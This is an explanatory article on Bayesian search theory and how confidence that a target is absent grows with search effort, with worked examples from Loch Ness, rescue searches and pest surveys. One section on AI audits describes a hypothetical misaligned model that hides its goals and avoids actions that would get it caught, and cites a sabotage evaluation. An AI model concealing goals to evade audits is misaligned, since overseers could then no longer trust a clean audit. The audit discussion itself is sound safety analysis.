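# How confidence that a search target is absent grows with search effort

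## What has to be known before a failed search can count as evidence of absence?

When a search fails to find something that may never have existed, the failure bears on whether it exists, and probability theory can be used to calculate how strongly. Most of the tools come from search theory, the applied science used to find lost ships and survivors adrift at sea. The same calculation now matters to people who examine AI models for hidden goals.

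In 2003, a team working for the BBC searched Loch Ness with 600 sonar beams, using satellite navigation to avoid leaving gaps. They hoped to detect the distorted echo that air in a large animal's lungs would produce, but they found no monster. One of the surveyors said, "We have covered everything in this loch" (CBS News, *Nessie's Secret Is Safe*). How sure can we now be that no such animal is there?

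The Loch Ness survey can't show by itself that the animal is absent. That also depends on how likely the animal was to be there before the search, how much the team searched, and how likely that much searching was to find an animal that was there. On the first point, CBS News noted that the youngest fossils of the plesiosaur, the extinct marine reptile that many sightings resemble, are 65 million years old, while the loch is about 10,000 years old. On the second, the team used 600 sonar beams and searched from shoreline to shoreline.

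The chance of detection is the hardest of the three to determine. The sonar picked up a buoy that, according to BBC News' *BBC 'proves' Nessie does not exist* (2003), sat several metres down as a test of the equipment. A test on a target known to be present is called a positive control. Detecting one buoy shows that the sonar was working, but not how often it would have detected a moving animal in a deep, steep-sided lake.

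### Probability, odds and Bayes' theorem

A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain) that expresses how strongly one's information supports a claim. The prior probability is the one held before a new observation, and the posterior probability is the one held after it. If the prior probability that the target (the thing sought) is present, p, is 0.2, then the prior probability that it is absent is 0.8. The confidence of absence, C, is the posterior probability that the target is absent, given that the search so far has found nothing.

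Getting from prior to posterior takes one idea, conditional probability. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, illustrates it with a card player who glimpses that a card is red. Before the glimpse the card had a 1 in 52 chance of being the ace of hearts. Afterwards the chance is 1 in 26, because the glimpse has ruled out the black half of the deck. In general, the probability of a hypothesis H given an observation O is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of O. A line of algebra turns this into Bayes' theorem:

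P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O)

Suppose 20 of 100 lakes hold the target, and a search finds the target half the time when it is there. Searching all 100 lakes finds the target in 10 and nothing in the other 90. Of those 90, 10 still hold the target, so the probability that the target is present after a failed search is 10/90, or about 0.11. A failed search therefore raises confidence that the target is absent from 0.80 to about 0.89.

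Odds make the same sum shorter. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Write Bayes' theorem once for presence and once for absence, divide the first by the second, and P(O) drops out:

posterior odds of presence = prior odds of presence × P(nothing found | present) / P(nothing found | absent)

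The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio of a null result. In the example it is 1/2 divided by 1, which lowers the odds from 1:4 to 1:8, a probability of 1/9 as before. Many calculations use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because the effects of successive searches can then be added instead of multiplied.

### A prior that leaves room for absence

A failed search is evidence of absence only to someone who allowed at the start that the target might be absent. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, use the example of Sherlock Holmes, who deduces that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl and is certain of it. As he finds each bust empty, his probability that the pearl is in one of the six stays at 1, and only the probability that it is in the next bust rises. Someone who began with a probability of one half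 that the busts held the pearl would have become more doubtful with each empty bust. Falk and her co-authors regard this doubter's position as more typical of real life.

Classical search theory mostly assumed that the target was somewhere in the search area. This is sensible for rescue work, since planners usually have good reason to think that somebody is missing. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), the planner draws a region large enough to contain every possible location of the survivors and assigns it an initial probability of 100%. The handbook acknowledges that an alert may rest on concern alone, without certainty that an accident took place. But the probabilities of the sub-areas still add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for the case in which the boat was never in trouble.

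Mathematicians worked with a simpler version of the problem, in which an object lies in one of several boxes and the searcher knows the probability of each box and the chance of overlooking the object when looking in the right one. The box probabilities sum to one. In 1967 Milton Chew let them sum to less than one and assigned the remainder to one further location that the searcher cannot search, which could be "the rest of the world". The search may then go on forever without success, so the searcher needs a rule for when to stop as well as where to look next.

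That remainder can mean either that the target does not exist or that it exists somewhere the search never looks. The search is certain to find nothing in both cases, so its failure does not change how probable one is relative to the other. Suppose the prior probability that the target exists is 0.2, and a quarter of that, 0.05, belongs to places out of reach. Absence, at 0.8, starts out sixteen times as probable as an out-of-reach target, and it is still sixteen times as probable after a thousand failed looks.

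A thorough search can rule out only the places it covered. In another problem from Falk and her co-authors, an assistant puts a letter in one of eight desk drawers 80% of the time and leaves it somewhere else the other 20%. If a thorough search finds all eight drawers empty, the letter is not in the desk, but it may still be somewhere else. Confusing the two conclusions might waste an afternoon when the target is a letter, but people could be hurt if searchers report that a bomb is not in the building when they have checked only some of the rooms.

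### Effort, coverage and the chance of detection

The Coast Guard handbook defines search effort as the distance travelled within the search area multiplied by the sensor's sweep width, which is roughly the width of the strip it effectively searches. Hours spent are a poor measure of effort because an hour with a good sensor achieves more than an hour with a bad one. Coverage is effort divided by the size of the area. For example, an aircraft with a sweep width of one mile that flies 100 miles over 100 square miles of sea achieves a coverage of 1.

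A coverage of 1 does not mean that the crew has seen everything. With a perfect sensor and perfectly spaced parallel tracks it would. If the tracks fall at random, some strips get two passes and others none, and the chance of finding a target that is there comes to only 63%. The general formula for random search is

probability of detection = 1 − e^(−z)

where z is the coverage and e is the constant 2.718... This is the exponential detection function: the probability of having found a present target, as a function of cumulative effort. What remains, e^(−z), is the miss probability, the chance that the whole search finds nothing although the target is present.

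| Coverage (z) | Chance of finding a present target | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The formula assumes that the target stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the search space, and that the looks are independent and scattered at random over that space. Each look is placed without regard to earlier ones, so later effort partly covers areas already searched. The handbook's derivation also assumes a sensor that detects any target within its strip and none beyond it. This last assumption matters little, because for almost any reasonable sensor the random-search result depends only on coverage.

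The random-search formula is often too pessimistic, because real searchers do not move at random. The Coast Guard treats it as a lower bound on what an organised search should achieve. At a coverage of 1, the formula gives a 63% chance of detection, while the Coast Guard's standard model of visual search along parallel tracks gives 79%. But drift, bad weather and navigation errors make real searches more random, and the handbook suggests that the formula may be a reasonable estimate once these are taken into account. Systematic mistakes, such as flying a pattern designed for a stationary object when the object is drifting, can reduce the chance of detection below what the formula predicts.

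Most searches have no sweep width, but z can still be defined as cumulative effort scaled so that the probability of missing a present target is e^(−z). Any miss probability above zero can be written this way, but it is a further assumption that z grows in proportion to effort, so that twice the work gives twice the coverage. For independent searches, the values of z add. If one search would find a present target 60% of the time and a second would find it 70% of the time, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and their z values, 0.92 and 1.20, sum to 2.12.

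All these figures assume that the target is present. In the handbook's example, the search had a 75% chance of detecting an eight-person liferaft if one was there. The prior is the probability, before the search, that one was there.

Another simplification is to assume no false alarms, meaning that the search never reports a target that is absent. The Coast Guard builds this assumption into its terminology by using "detection" to mean a true detection with identification. International Ice Patrol radar picks up ships as well as icebergs, so operators compute each object's course and speed to tell them apart. When searchers check every apparent find this way, a search for an absent target always produces a null result. The likelihood ratio of a null result is then the miss probability, e^(−z), so a failed search multiplies the odds of presence by that factor.

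### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Stephens argues that the maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false when people have actually looked. In two such cases, Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, invoked the maxim in 2002 when UN inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan applied it to the lack of evidence for intelligent life on other planets.

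A short argument shows why. A search can end in a find or in nothing, and the prior has to equal the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by the chance of that ending. With no false alarms, the probability of presence after a find is 1. So

p = P(find) × 1 + P(nothing) × P(present | nothing)

The probability of presence before the search, p, is the average of the probabilities after a find and after finding nothing, weighted by the chance of each outcome. A find raises the probability to 1, so if p is less than 1 and a find was possible, finding nothing must lower it. In the example of the 100 lakes, 0.2 = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.11, so finding nothing lowers the probability of presence from 0.2 to 0.11. If a find was impossible, P(nothing) is 1 and the probability stays at p. The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence therefore holds only if the search had no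 chance at all of finding the target.

Stephens gives the example of a bear that may have visited his cabin. If he looks for tracks in the snow and sees none, that is evidence that no bear came. If he never looks, the fact that he has seen no tracks is not evidence. Looking and finding none is not evidence either if he shares the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks, because the snow would be smooth whether or not a bear had come.

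The same search can provide evidence against one target but little against another. Geneticists led by Neil Gemmell took 250 water samples from Loch Ness and compared the DNA in them with global databases (University of Otago, 2019). They found no reptile DNA, which counts against a plesiosaur. They found eel DNA almost everywhere, but DNA does not reveal the size of the animal that shed it, so the results would have been much the same whether or not a few of the eels were giants. Gemmell therefore did not rule out a giant eel.

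Associated Press' *Robot finds 'monster' in Loch Ness* (2016) reports that an underwater robot came across a nine-metre model monster that had sunk in the loch during the production of a 1970 film. This does not refute the sonar team that found nothing in 2003, because their null result was evidence against a large living animal with air in its lungs, not against a film prop on the lake bed.

The argument shows only that confidence in absence should rise. As Stephens points out, it does not show by how much, or that absence is more probable than presence all things considered. Rumsfeld and Sagan may also have meant only the weaker, correct claim that failing to find a thing does not logically entail that it is absent.

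### The same question in audits of AI models

In a model audit, an auditor looks for hidden goals or behaviours in an AI model by talking to it, testing it or inspecting its internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) count such audits among the key challenges for deploying the most advanced models safely. An auditor who finds nothing is in the same position as the sonar team, because the model may have no hidden goal or the audit may have missed it.

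The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether four of Anthropic's Claude models would sabotage AI safety research by placing them in simulated research jobs, drawing on a suite of 297 scenarios. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no unprompted sabotage. The AI grader flagged a few apparent cases, but here too manual review showed that they were false alarms. The institute still declined to conclude that the models would never sabotage such research, because it had tested a limited number of scenarios and the models could tell its tests from real use when asked.

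An AI model may also hide the evidence that an audit is looking for. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers a model that is misaligned (it pursues goals its developers did not intend) and avoids any action that might get it caught. A clean record would then not be sufficient evidence of alignment. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for its earlier models, because they lacked the ability to hide such goals reliably and would have revealed them at some point. This amounts to claiming that the miss probability was low for those models. Anthropic gives the track record less weight for Claude Mythos Preview, which is more capable.

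Auditors can at least rule out an instrument that detects nothing. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), an audit of several kinds of language model, proposes accepting a clean verdict only if a positive control has passed on the same copy of the model. The moored buoy served this purpose in Loch Ness.

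## How is the probability that the target is present updated after a failed search?

After one search of each of the 100 lakes, the searchers have found nothing in 90, and 10 of those still hold the target. If they search the 90 again, with the same even chance of finding a target that is there, they find it in 5 more. That leaves 85 lakes where two searches have failed, 5 of which hold the target. A third round leaves, on average, 82.5 lakes where every search has failed, 2.5 of which hold the target. For a lake where every search has failed, the probability that the target is present falls from 20% before any search to 11% after one, 5.9% after two and 3.0% after three.

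No search can remove the 80 lakes without a target from the count, but each search halves the number of lakes with an undetected target. The general formula uses these two quantities.

### From separate looks to continuous effort

Suppose a search consists of n independent looks, each of which finds the target with probability q if it is present. The probability that all n looks miss a present target is (1 − q)^n. If the target is absent and there are no false alarms, every look finds nothing.

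A searcher can therefore end up with nothing in two ways. Either the target is present and every look missed it, which has probability p(1 − q)^n, or the target is absent, which has probability 1 − p. The posterior probability of presence is the share of the total that comes from missed targets:

P(present | n failed looks) = p(1 − q)^n / (1 − p + p(1 − q)^n)

Waddle, Grear and colleagues (2020), in *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey*, used a version of this formula when they looked for a fungus that is killing salamanders in Europe and might have reached North America. Each captured animal counted as one look. They assumed that 10% of the animals at an infected site would carry the fungus and that a swab would detect it on 75% of carriers, so q was 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. They aimed for 30 animals per site. If a site is infected, the probability that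 all 30 swabs are negative is 0.925^30, or about 0.096. With a prior of 0.2, the probability that the site is infected falls to 2.4% after 30 negative swabs. None of the survey's 11,189 samples tested positive.

Looks often differ in quality. In that case the product of their separate miss probabilities takes the place of (1 − q)^n.

Effort does not always come in separate looks, though. A ship may tow a sonar for days without a break. To handle this, cut a coverage of z into n thin slices and treat each slice as a look that finds a present target with probability z/n. All n slices miss with probability (1 − z/n)^n. For a coverage of 1, ten slices give a miss probability of 0.349 and a hundred give 0.366. Ever finer slices approach 0.368, which is e^(−1). For any coverage the limit is e^(−z), the miss probability of random search, and the posterior becomes

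P(present | nothing found) = p·e^(−z) / (1 − p + p·e^(−z))

Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, model a search for an object that is probably but not certainly in the area. If the object is present, a search of length t finds it with probability 1 − e^(−at), where a is the detection rate, so the coverage is a × t. They mainly study a searcher who does not know a. When the searcher does know it, their model reduces to the formula above.

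The discrete and continuous forms are the same formula in different units. n looks are equivalent to a coverage of z = −n ln(1 − q), so the 30 swabs are equivalent to 2.34.

### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

The posterior probability of absence has the same denominator as the posterior probability of presence, with 1 − p on top. Dividing one by the other removes the denominator:

posterior odds of presence = [p/(1 − p)] × e^(−z)

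Taking natural logarithms gives

log-odds after the search = log-odds before the search − z

Each unit of coverage lowers the log-odds of presence by one, regardless of the prior or how much searching came before. A prior of 0.2 has log-odds of −1.39, and coverages of 1, 2 and 3 lower this to −2.39, −3.39 and −4.39.

Codebreakers used this method in the Second World War. Turing (2015), *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that the British government long kept secret, illustrates it with an example that has the same prior. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of these men die in bed, compared with one in four of the rest, so learning that a man died in bed multiplies the odds of heart failure by 8/3. Cipher problems could involve thousands of such factors, so Turing added their logarithms instead of multiplying them. He measured evidence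 in decibans, with ten decibans multiplying the odds by ten. On this scale, prior odds of 1 to 4 are −6 decibans, and each unit of coverage without a find subtracts another 4.3.

The confidence of absence is 1 divided by (1 + the odds of presence), so

C = 1 / (1 + [p/(1 − p)]·e^(−z))

This is a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that also describes a population growing towards a limit. The table gives its values for the running example, p = 0.2, and for a higher and a lower prior.

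| Coverage (z) | C if p = 0.05 | C if p = 0.2 | C if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 98.1% | 91.6% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 99.96% | 99.8% | 99.3% |

In all three columns the gains shrink from the start, because the slope of the curve is C(1 − C), which is largest when C is 50%, and all three priors begin at or above that level. If a searcher starts out 90% sure that the target is present, the gains grow before they shrink, and the curve shows its full S shape. Confidence of absence begins at 10% and rises to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94% over five units of coverage, with the largest gain coming from the third unit.

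The curve is logistic in effort only if coverage grows in proportion to effort. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* (Fanshawe, 2015) describes a case where it does not, in which the searcher never overlooks a target and never checks the same place twice. After the searcher has checked a fraction f of the places, the miss probability is 1 − f and the posterior probability of presence is p(1 − f)/(1 − pf). With p = 0.2, the posterior falls to 11% halfway through and to zero at the end. Fanshawe calls this a law of increasing returns, because each further tenth of the space lowers the probability by more than the tenth before it. If the searcher instead spreads the same total effort at random over the space, coverage reaches 1 and the probability of presence is still 8.4% at the end.

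For a given prior, the posterior depends only on the overall probability that the search misses a target that is present. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* uses the example of the missing airliner MH370, assuming a 20% chance that the wreckage is in some area and an 80% chance that the equipment finds it if it is there. After a failed search, the chance that the wreckage is in the area falls to just under 5%. Fanshawe's perfect searcher, starting from the same 20%, reaches the same figure after checking 80% of the places.

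### Detection probability is not confidence of absence

People who report a failed search often give a single percentage, which is easy to misread. If a search has a 90% chance of finding a target that is present, its failure doesn't mean the target is 90% likely to be absent. The search's overall chance of success is also below 90%, unless the target is certain to be there.

The detection probability, 1 − e^(−z), is the chance that the search finds the target if the target is present. The chance that the search succeeds is p(1 − e^(−z)), where p is the probability, before the search, that the target is present. The confidence of absence is the probability that the target is absent, given that the search has failed. The figures below are for a search with a detection probability of 90%.

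| Prior probability of presence | Detection probability if present | Chance that the search succeeds | Confidence of absence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 4.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 18% | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 45% | 90.9% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 52.6% |

A detection probability of 90% equals the confidence of absence only when the prior probability of presence is about 0.53. In the running example, the confidence of absence is 97.6%, so taking it to be 90% is too cautious. For someone who started out 90% sure that the target was present, 90% is far too confident, because the target is still almost as likely to be present as absent.

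These distinctions matter less in classical search theory. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) calculate the chance that a search succeeds by multiplying the detection probability in each map cell by the prior probability that the object is there, then adding the results. Their prior probabilities sum to one because the wreckage had to be somewhere, so p, the total probability that the target is present, is 1. The chance of success therefore equals the overall detection probability, and the confidence of absence stays at zero however long the search goes on.

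Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, address managers who find no survivors after trying to wipe out a pest. They warn that the follow-up search's sensitivity, or detection probability, is not by itself a suitable indicator of success. In one of their examples, a manager is 80% sure that the pest is gone and runs a search with a sensitivity of 60%. In another, a manager is only 50% sure but runs a search with a sensitivity of 90%. If both searches find nothing, both managers should be 90.9% sure that the pest is gone. The odds that it is still present are 0.1 in each case, calculated as 1/4 × 0.4 for the first manager and 1 × 0.1 for the second.

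The mistake, called the inverse fallacy, is to treat the probability of A given B as the probability of B given A. Wintle, Walshe and colleagues, in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, cite three published papers as examples of it. In their own example, six surveys of a site each have a 50% chance of detecting a species that lives there, so all six miss a resident species with probability 0.5^6, or 1.6%. The chance that the species is present after six failed surveys also depends on how common it is at comparable sites. That chance is 0.5% if the species lives at one in four of them and about 4.5% if it lives at three in four. Someone committing the inverse fallacy would put it at 1.6% in both cases.

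### Why an expected null result changes little

The prior equals the average of the probabilities after a find and after a failed search, weighted by the chance of each result. For the search with a 90% detection probability and a prior of 20%, there is an 18% chance of a find, which raises the probability to 100%, and an 82% chance of a failure, which lowers it to about 2.4%. The weighted average is 20%.

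*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same balance holds for Bayesian updating in general, for any number of future observations. In one example, an analyst wonders whether the chance of success in repeated trials is exactly one half or some unknown value. After five successes in a row, the analyst gives the second possibility a probability of 0.84. A sixth success, which has a probability of about 0.80, would raise this to 0.90, and a failure, with a probability of about 0.20, would lower it to 0.60. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.84.

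It follows that no search will, on average, increase the searcher's confidence that the target is absent. Yudkowsky makes the general point in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that one can look for evidence to test a belief but not to confirm it. A more powerful search gives more confidence of absence if it fails, but it is also more likely to find the target.

Yudkowsky also applies the rule to people who count every outcome in favour of their theory. Anyone who takes a lack of sabotage as evidence of a secret network of saboteurs would have to accept sabotage as evidence against such a network. For the same reason, a searcher cannot treat an empty result as a sign that the target is present and hiding well.

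Rearranging the average shows how far a failed search can move belief:

fall in the probability of presence = chance that the search would have succeeded × confidence of absence afterwards

Confidence in absence cannot exceed 1, so the probability of presence can never fall by more than the search's chance of success. If a null result was 99% certain in advance, it can lower the probability of presence by at most one percentage point. In *Making Sense of Absence*, Robinson, Camac and Hollings (2017) start with a probability of 0.7 that the Mediterranean fruit fly is absent. A null result from one layout of very weak traps raises this only to 0.716, which implies that the layout had about a 2% chance of catching anything. A null result with 25 traps in each of the 120 cells on the map would raise the probability of absence to 0.757.

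However, a small change in probability can be a large change in odds. A search may be almost certain to find nothing because it is weak or because the target is unlikely to be present. Suppose the prior probability of presence is 0.2 and the search has only a 5% chance of finding the target if it is present. The search then has a 99% chance of finding nothing, and failure raises confidence of absence from 80% to 80.8%. Now suppose the prior is 0.01 and the search has a 99% chance of finding the target if it is present. This search also has a 99% chance of finding nothing, and failure raises confidence of absence from 99% to 99.99%. Both increases are less than one percentage point, but the thorough search cuts the chance that the target is present to about a hundredth of what it was, while the weak search barely reduces it.

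### The order and timing of looks

Miss probabilities multiply, so the order of the searches does not affect the final confidence of absence. Wintle's team estimated that searching a stream at night detects an Australian tree frog 56% of the time when it is there, and that recording calls automatically detects it 35% of the time. With a prior probability of presence of 0.2, a failed night search raises confidence of absence from 80% to 90.1%, and a failed recording then raises it to 93.3%. If the recording comes first, confidence rises to 86.0% and then to the same 93.3%. The night search adds ten percentage points when it comes first and seven when it comes second, but it adds 0.82 to the log-odds of absence either way.

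A searcher can therefore update after every look or once at the end. Stone and colleagues updated after each of four failed searches for the Air France wreckage, using each posterior as the prior for the next search. They would have reached the same probability map in one step by multiplying the four miss probabilities at each location. Ten hours of failed searching in one day have the same effect as ten hours spread over ten weeks, provided that each hour is equally effective and the target neither arrives nor leaves in the meantime.

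Multiplication also requires the looks to be independent, meaning that missing a present target once does not make missing it again more likely. Stone and colleagues had reason to doubt this for the aircraft's two locator beacons. They gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and gave the listening equipment a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the equipment would detect at least one of them 92% of the time. If they survived or failed together, the chance of detection was 72%, and further passes could not raise it above 80%. Investigators later recovered one beacon, and it gave no signal even with a fully charged battery.

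The date of a search matters when the target could arrive later. The salamander survey ran from 2014 to 2017, and Waddle and colleagues could not rule out that the fungus had recently reached a site they had not sampled. They recommended continued surveillance because infected animals could still introduce the fungus.

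## How much more effort does each step up in confidence cost?

With a prior probability of presence of 0.2, the first unit of coverage raises confidence of absence by 11.6 percentage points. The fifth takes the same amount of work but raises it by only 0.3 points, because confidence follows a logistic curve that flattens as it approaches 100%. Inverting the curve gives the effort needed to reach any chosen level of confidence.

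### The gain from the next unit of effort

Write r for the prior odds of presence, p/(1 − p), so that C = 1/(1 + r·e^(−z)). Differentiating with respect to coverage gives

dC/dz = r·e^(−z) / (1 + r·e^(−z))²

The right-hand side is the product of 1/(1 + r·e^(−z)), which is C, and r·e^(−z)/(1 + r·e^(−z)), which is the probability that the target is present, 1 − C. So

dC/dz = C(1 − C)

The gain from a little more searching therefore depends only on the searcher's current confidence, not on whether that confidence came from the prior or from a long search. The slope is 0.25 at a confidence of 50%, 0.16 at 80%, 0.09 at 90% and just under 0.01 at 99%.

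Confidence in absence rises slowly with effort at both ends of the curve. When the target is almost certainly absent, there is little probability of presence left to remove. When it is almost certainly present, a failed search reduces the odds of presence by the usual factor, but the odds are so high that the probability barely changes. For example, one unit of coverage reduces odds of 99 to 1 to about 36 to 1, which lowers the probability that the target is there only from 99% to 97%.

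Confidence that the target is absent therefore grows faster with added coverage until it reaches 50%, and more slowly after that. With p = 0.9, it reaches 50% at a coverage of ln 9, or 2.20. With p = 0.2, it is already above 50% before the search begins, so its growth slows from the start.

| Unit of coverage | Gain if p = 0.9 (points) | C afterwards | Gain if p = 0.2 (points) | C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
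| First | 13.2 | 23.2% | 11.6 | 91.6% |
| Second | 21.9 | 45.1% | 5.1 | 96.7% |
| Third | 24.0 | 69.1% | 2.0 | 98.8% |
| Fourth | 16.8 | 85.8% | 0.8 | 99.5% |
| Fifth | 8.4 | 94.3% | 0.3 | 99.8% |

The same pattern appeared in a hunt for Argentine ants on Kawau Island in New Zealand, described in *Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence in the eradication* (Ward, Anderson and Barron, 2016). A team laid poisoned bait over about three hectares, then surveyed the area four times with hand searches, baited vials and a sniffer dog, and found no ants. The researchers had started with a pessimistic prior, in which the probability that the bait had worked was most likely 0.25. In one version of their model, the second survey had a 64% chance of detecting a surviving colony, and the third and fourth had a 68% chance each. The second survey raised the probability that the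 ants were gone from 42% to 67%, the third raised it to 86% and the fourth to 95%. The second survey added more percentage points than either later survey, despite being slightly less likely to detect a colony, because the probability was close to 50% beforehand.

### The budget for a target confidence

Each unit of coverage adds one to the log-odds of absence. To find the coverage needed to go from a present confidence C₁ to a target confidence C₂, subtract one set of log-odds from the other:

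extra coverage = ln[C₂/(1 − C₂)] − ln[C₁/(1 − C₁)]

| Present confidence | Target confidence | Extra coverage | Factor by which the odds of presence fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 2.20 | 9 |
| 90% | 99% | 2.40 | 11 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 2.31 | 10.1 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 2.30 | 10.01 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| 80% | 95% | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| 80% | 99% | 3.21 | 24.75 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 5.52 | 249.75 |

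The steps in the first four rows require nearly the same amount of additional coverage. The odds of presence are 1 to 9 at 90% confidence, 1 to 99 at 99% and 1 to 999 at 99.9%. Each further nine divides the odds by a number closer to 10, so the extra coverage it requires approaches ln 10, or 2.30 units. In the running example, where confidence starts at 80%, reaching 99% takes 3.21 units and reaching 99.9% takes 5.52, or 72% more.

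Ramsey and colleagues express the required effort as the detection probability that the next search must have. A manager who is 90% sure that a pest is gone needs a search with a 53% chance of finding any survivors to become 95% sure, and one with a 91% chance to become 99% sure. The difference in effort is larger than the difference in detection probability. Under random search, 53% corresponds to a coverage of 0.75 and 91% to a coverage of 2.40, so the 99% target takes more than three times the effort. In the running example, the required detection probabilities are 96.0% for a target of 99% and 99.6% for a target of 99.9%.

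### Percentage points and nines

Returns to search effort shrink steeply in percentage points of confidence but stay constant in log-odds. If 2,000 of 10,000 lakes hold the target, searching every lake to a coverage of 3.21 misses about 81 targets. Another 2.31 units on each lake where nothing has turned up brings this down to 8, and a further 2.30 units brings it down to about 1. These last two rounds take almost the same effort per lake and each finds about nine-tenths of the remaining targets, so they add about the same log-odds. But the earlier round finds 73 targets and the later one finds 7, so the later round adds far fewer percentage points.

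The last two ant surveys had equal detection probabilities. They added 19.5 and 8.8 percentage points, but in log-odds they added 1.14 and 1.13.

In *Nines of safety* (2021), the mathematician Terence Tao proposes measuring safety in nines. One nine is a 90% chance of avoiding a bad outcome, two nines is 99%, and so on, so each added nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. Tao notes that success rates of 98% and 99% differ by 0.3 nines, while 50% and 51% differ by only 0.01. For a searcher, going from 98% to 99% confidence takes a coverage of 0.70, about 18 times the 0.04 needed to go from 50% to 51%. Tao's scale uses the probability of failure, while search effort is calculated from odds, but the two nearly agree above 90%. Turing's ban, equal to ten decibans, is almost the same size as a nine.

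When the target could do great harm, the remaining probability that it is present matters more than the percentage points of confidence gained. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point but removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. For this reason, people who set safety limits often work in powers of ten. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects such limits from several fields and writes them as base-10 log-odds. The limit for catastrophic aircraft failure is below −9 per flight hour, which is a probability of less than one in a billion.

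The difference between 99% and 99.9% is easier to see when the same risk recurs. According to the AI Safety Book's *Nines of Reliability*, an extra nine of reliability multiplies expected lifespan by ten when each failure would be ruinous. Likewise, an inspector who clears sites at 99% confidence can expect one false clearance in a hundred, compared with one in a thousand at 99.9%.

Small risks also add up when a conclusion covers many places. In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, managers declare ten zones free of a pest, each with 95% confidence. Assuming the zones are independent, the probability that all ten are free is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To be 95% confident about all ten together, the managers would need 99.5% confidence in each, which takes another 2.33 units of coverage per zone. Keeping the same overall confidence across ten times as many zones means cutting the risk of error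 in each zone to about a tenth.

New Zealand faces this problem on a national scale in its campaign to rid its wildlife of bovine tuberculosis. Nugent, Gormley and colleagues (2018), in *Roll-Back Eradication of Bovine Tuberculosis (TB) From Wildlife in New Zealand*, note that 95% confidence in each of about 800 zones leaves almost no chance that every zone is free of the disease. By the budget formula, 95% confidence in the whole country would take 6.7 more units of coverage in every zone. Nugent and his colleagues do not recommend this extra searching in each zone. Managers can treat a zone again if the disease returns, and cheap continuing surveillance, such as routine cattle testing, can build confidence for the whole country.

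Even when each additional nine of confidence takes the same effort, it is worth less than the one before. If a missed target would cause a billion dollars of damage, going from 90% to 99% reduces the expected loss by $90 million, going from 99% to 99.9% reduces it by $9 million, and the next nine reduces it by $0.9 million. Eventually another nine costs more than it saves, though that may take many nines if missing the target would be bad enough.

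### Days, looks and money

To turn coverage into time, divide it by the detection rate, a, which is the coverage that one day of searching achieves:

days needed = extra coverage / a

Michigan Public (2026) reports that in the latest search for MH370, Ocean Infinity searched for 28 days between March 2025 and January 2026 at a new site of 15,000 square kilometres, without a confirmed find. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that the prior probability that the wreckage lay in the site was 0.2, that the 28 days achieved a coverage of 1, and that a day at sea costs $200,000. Reaching 99% confidence that the wreckage is not in the site would then take 90 days and $18 million in total. Reaching 99.9% would take 155 days and $31 million in total, and each further nine (99.99%, then 99.999%) would add about 64 days and $13 million.

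Doubling the detection rate halves all these search times. A sonar with twice the coverage per day would reach 99% in 45 days and 99.9% in 77. It would be worth paying for if it cost less than twice as much per day, because each additional nine of confidence costs 2.30 times the daily cost divided by the daily coverage.

When effort comes in separate looks with detection probability q, the number of looks needed is

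n = extra coverage / −ln(1 − q)

rounded up to a whole number. In the salamander survey, where q was 0.075, thirty negative swabs are worth about one nine. Starting from a prior of 0.2, it takes 42 negative swabs to reach 99% confidence that a site is free of the fungus and 71 to reach 99.9%.

Wintle and colleagues used this formula to plan surveys for their tree frog. At the kind of site where the frog was most likely to live, 95% confidence that it was absent would take about 9 failed night searches or 18 nights of automatic recording. A night search is 1.6 times as likely as a recording to detect the frog (56% against 35%), but it provides 1.9 times the coverage (0.82 against 0.43), and coverage determines how many nights are needed. If the prior probability that the frog is present were 0.2, 99% confidence in its absence would take 4 night searches or 8 recordings. Recording is the cheaper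 method if a night of it costs less than about half as much as a night search.

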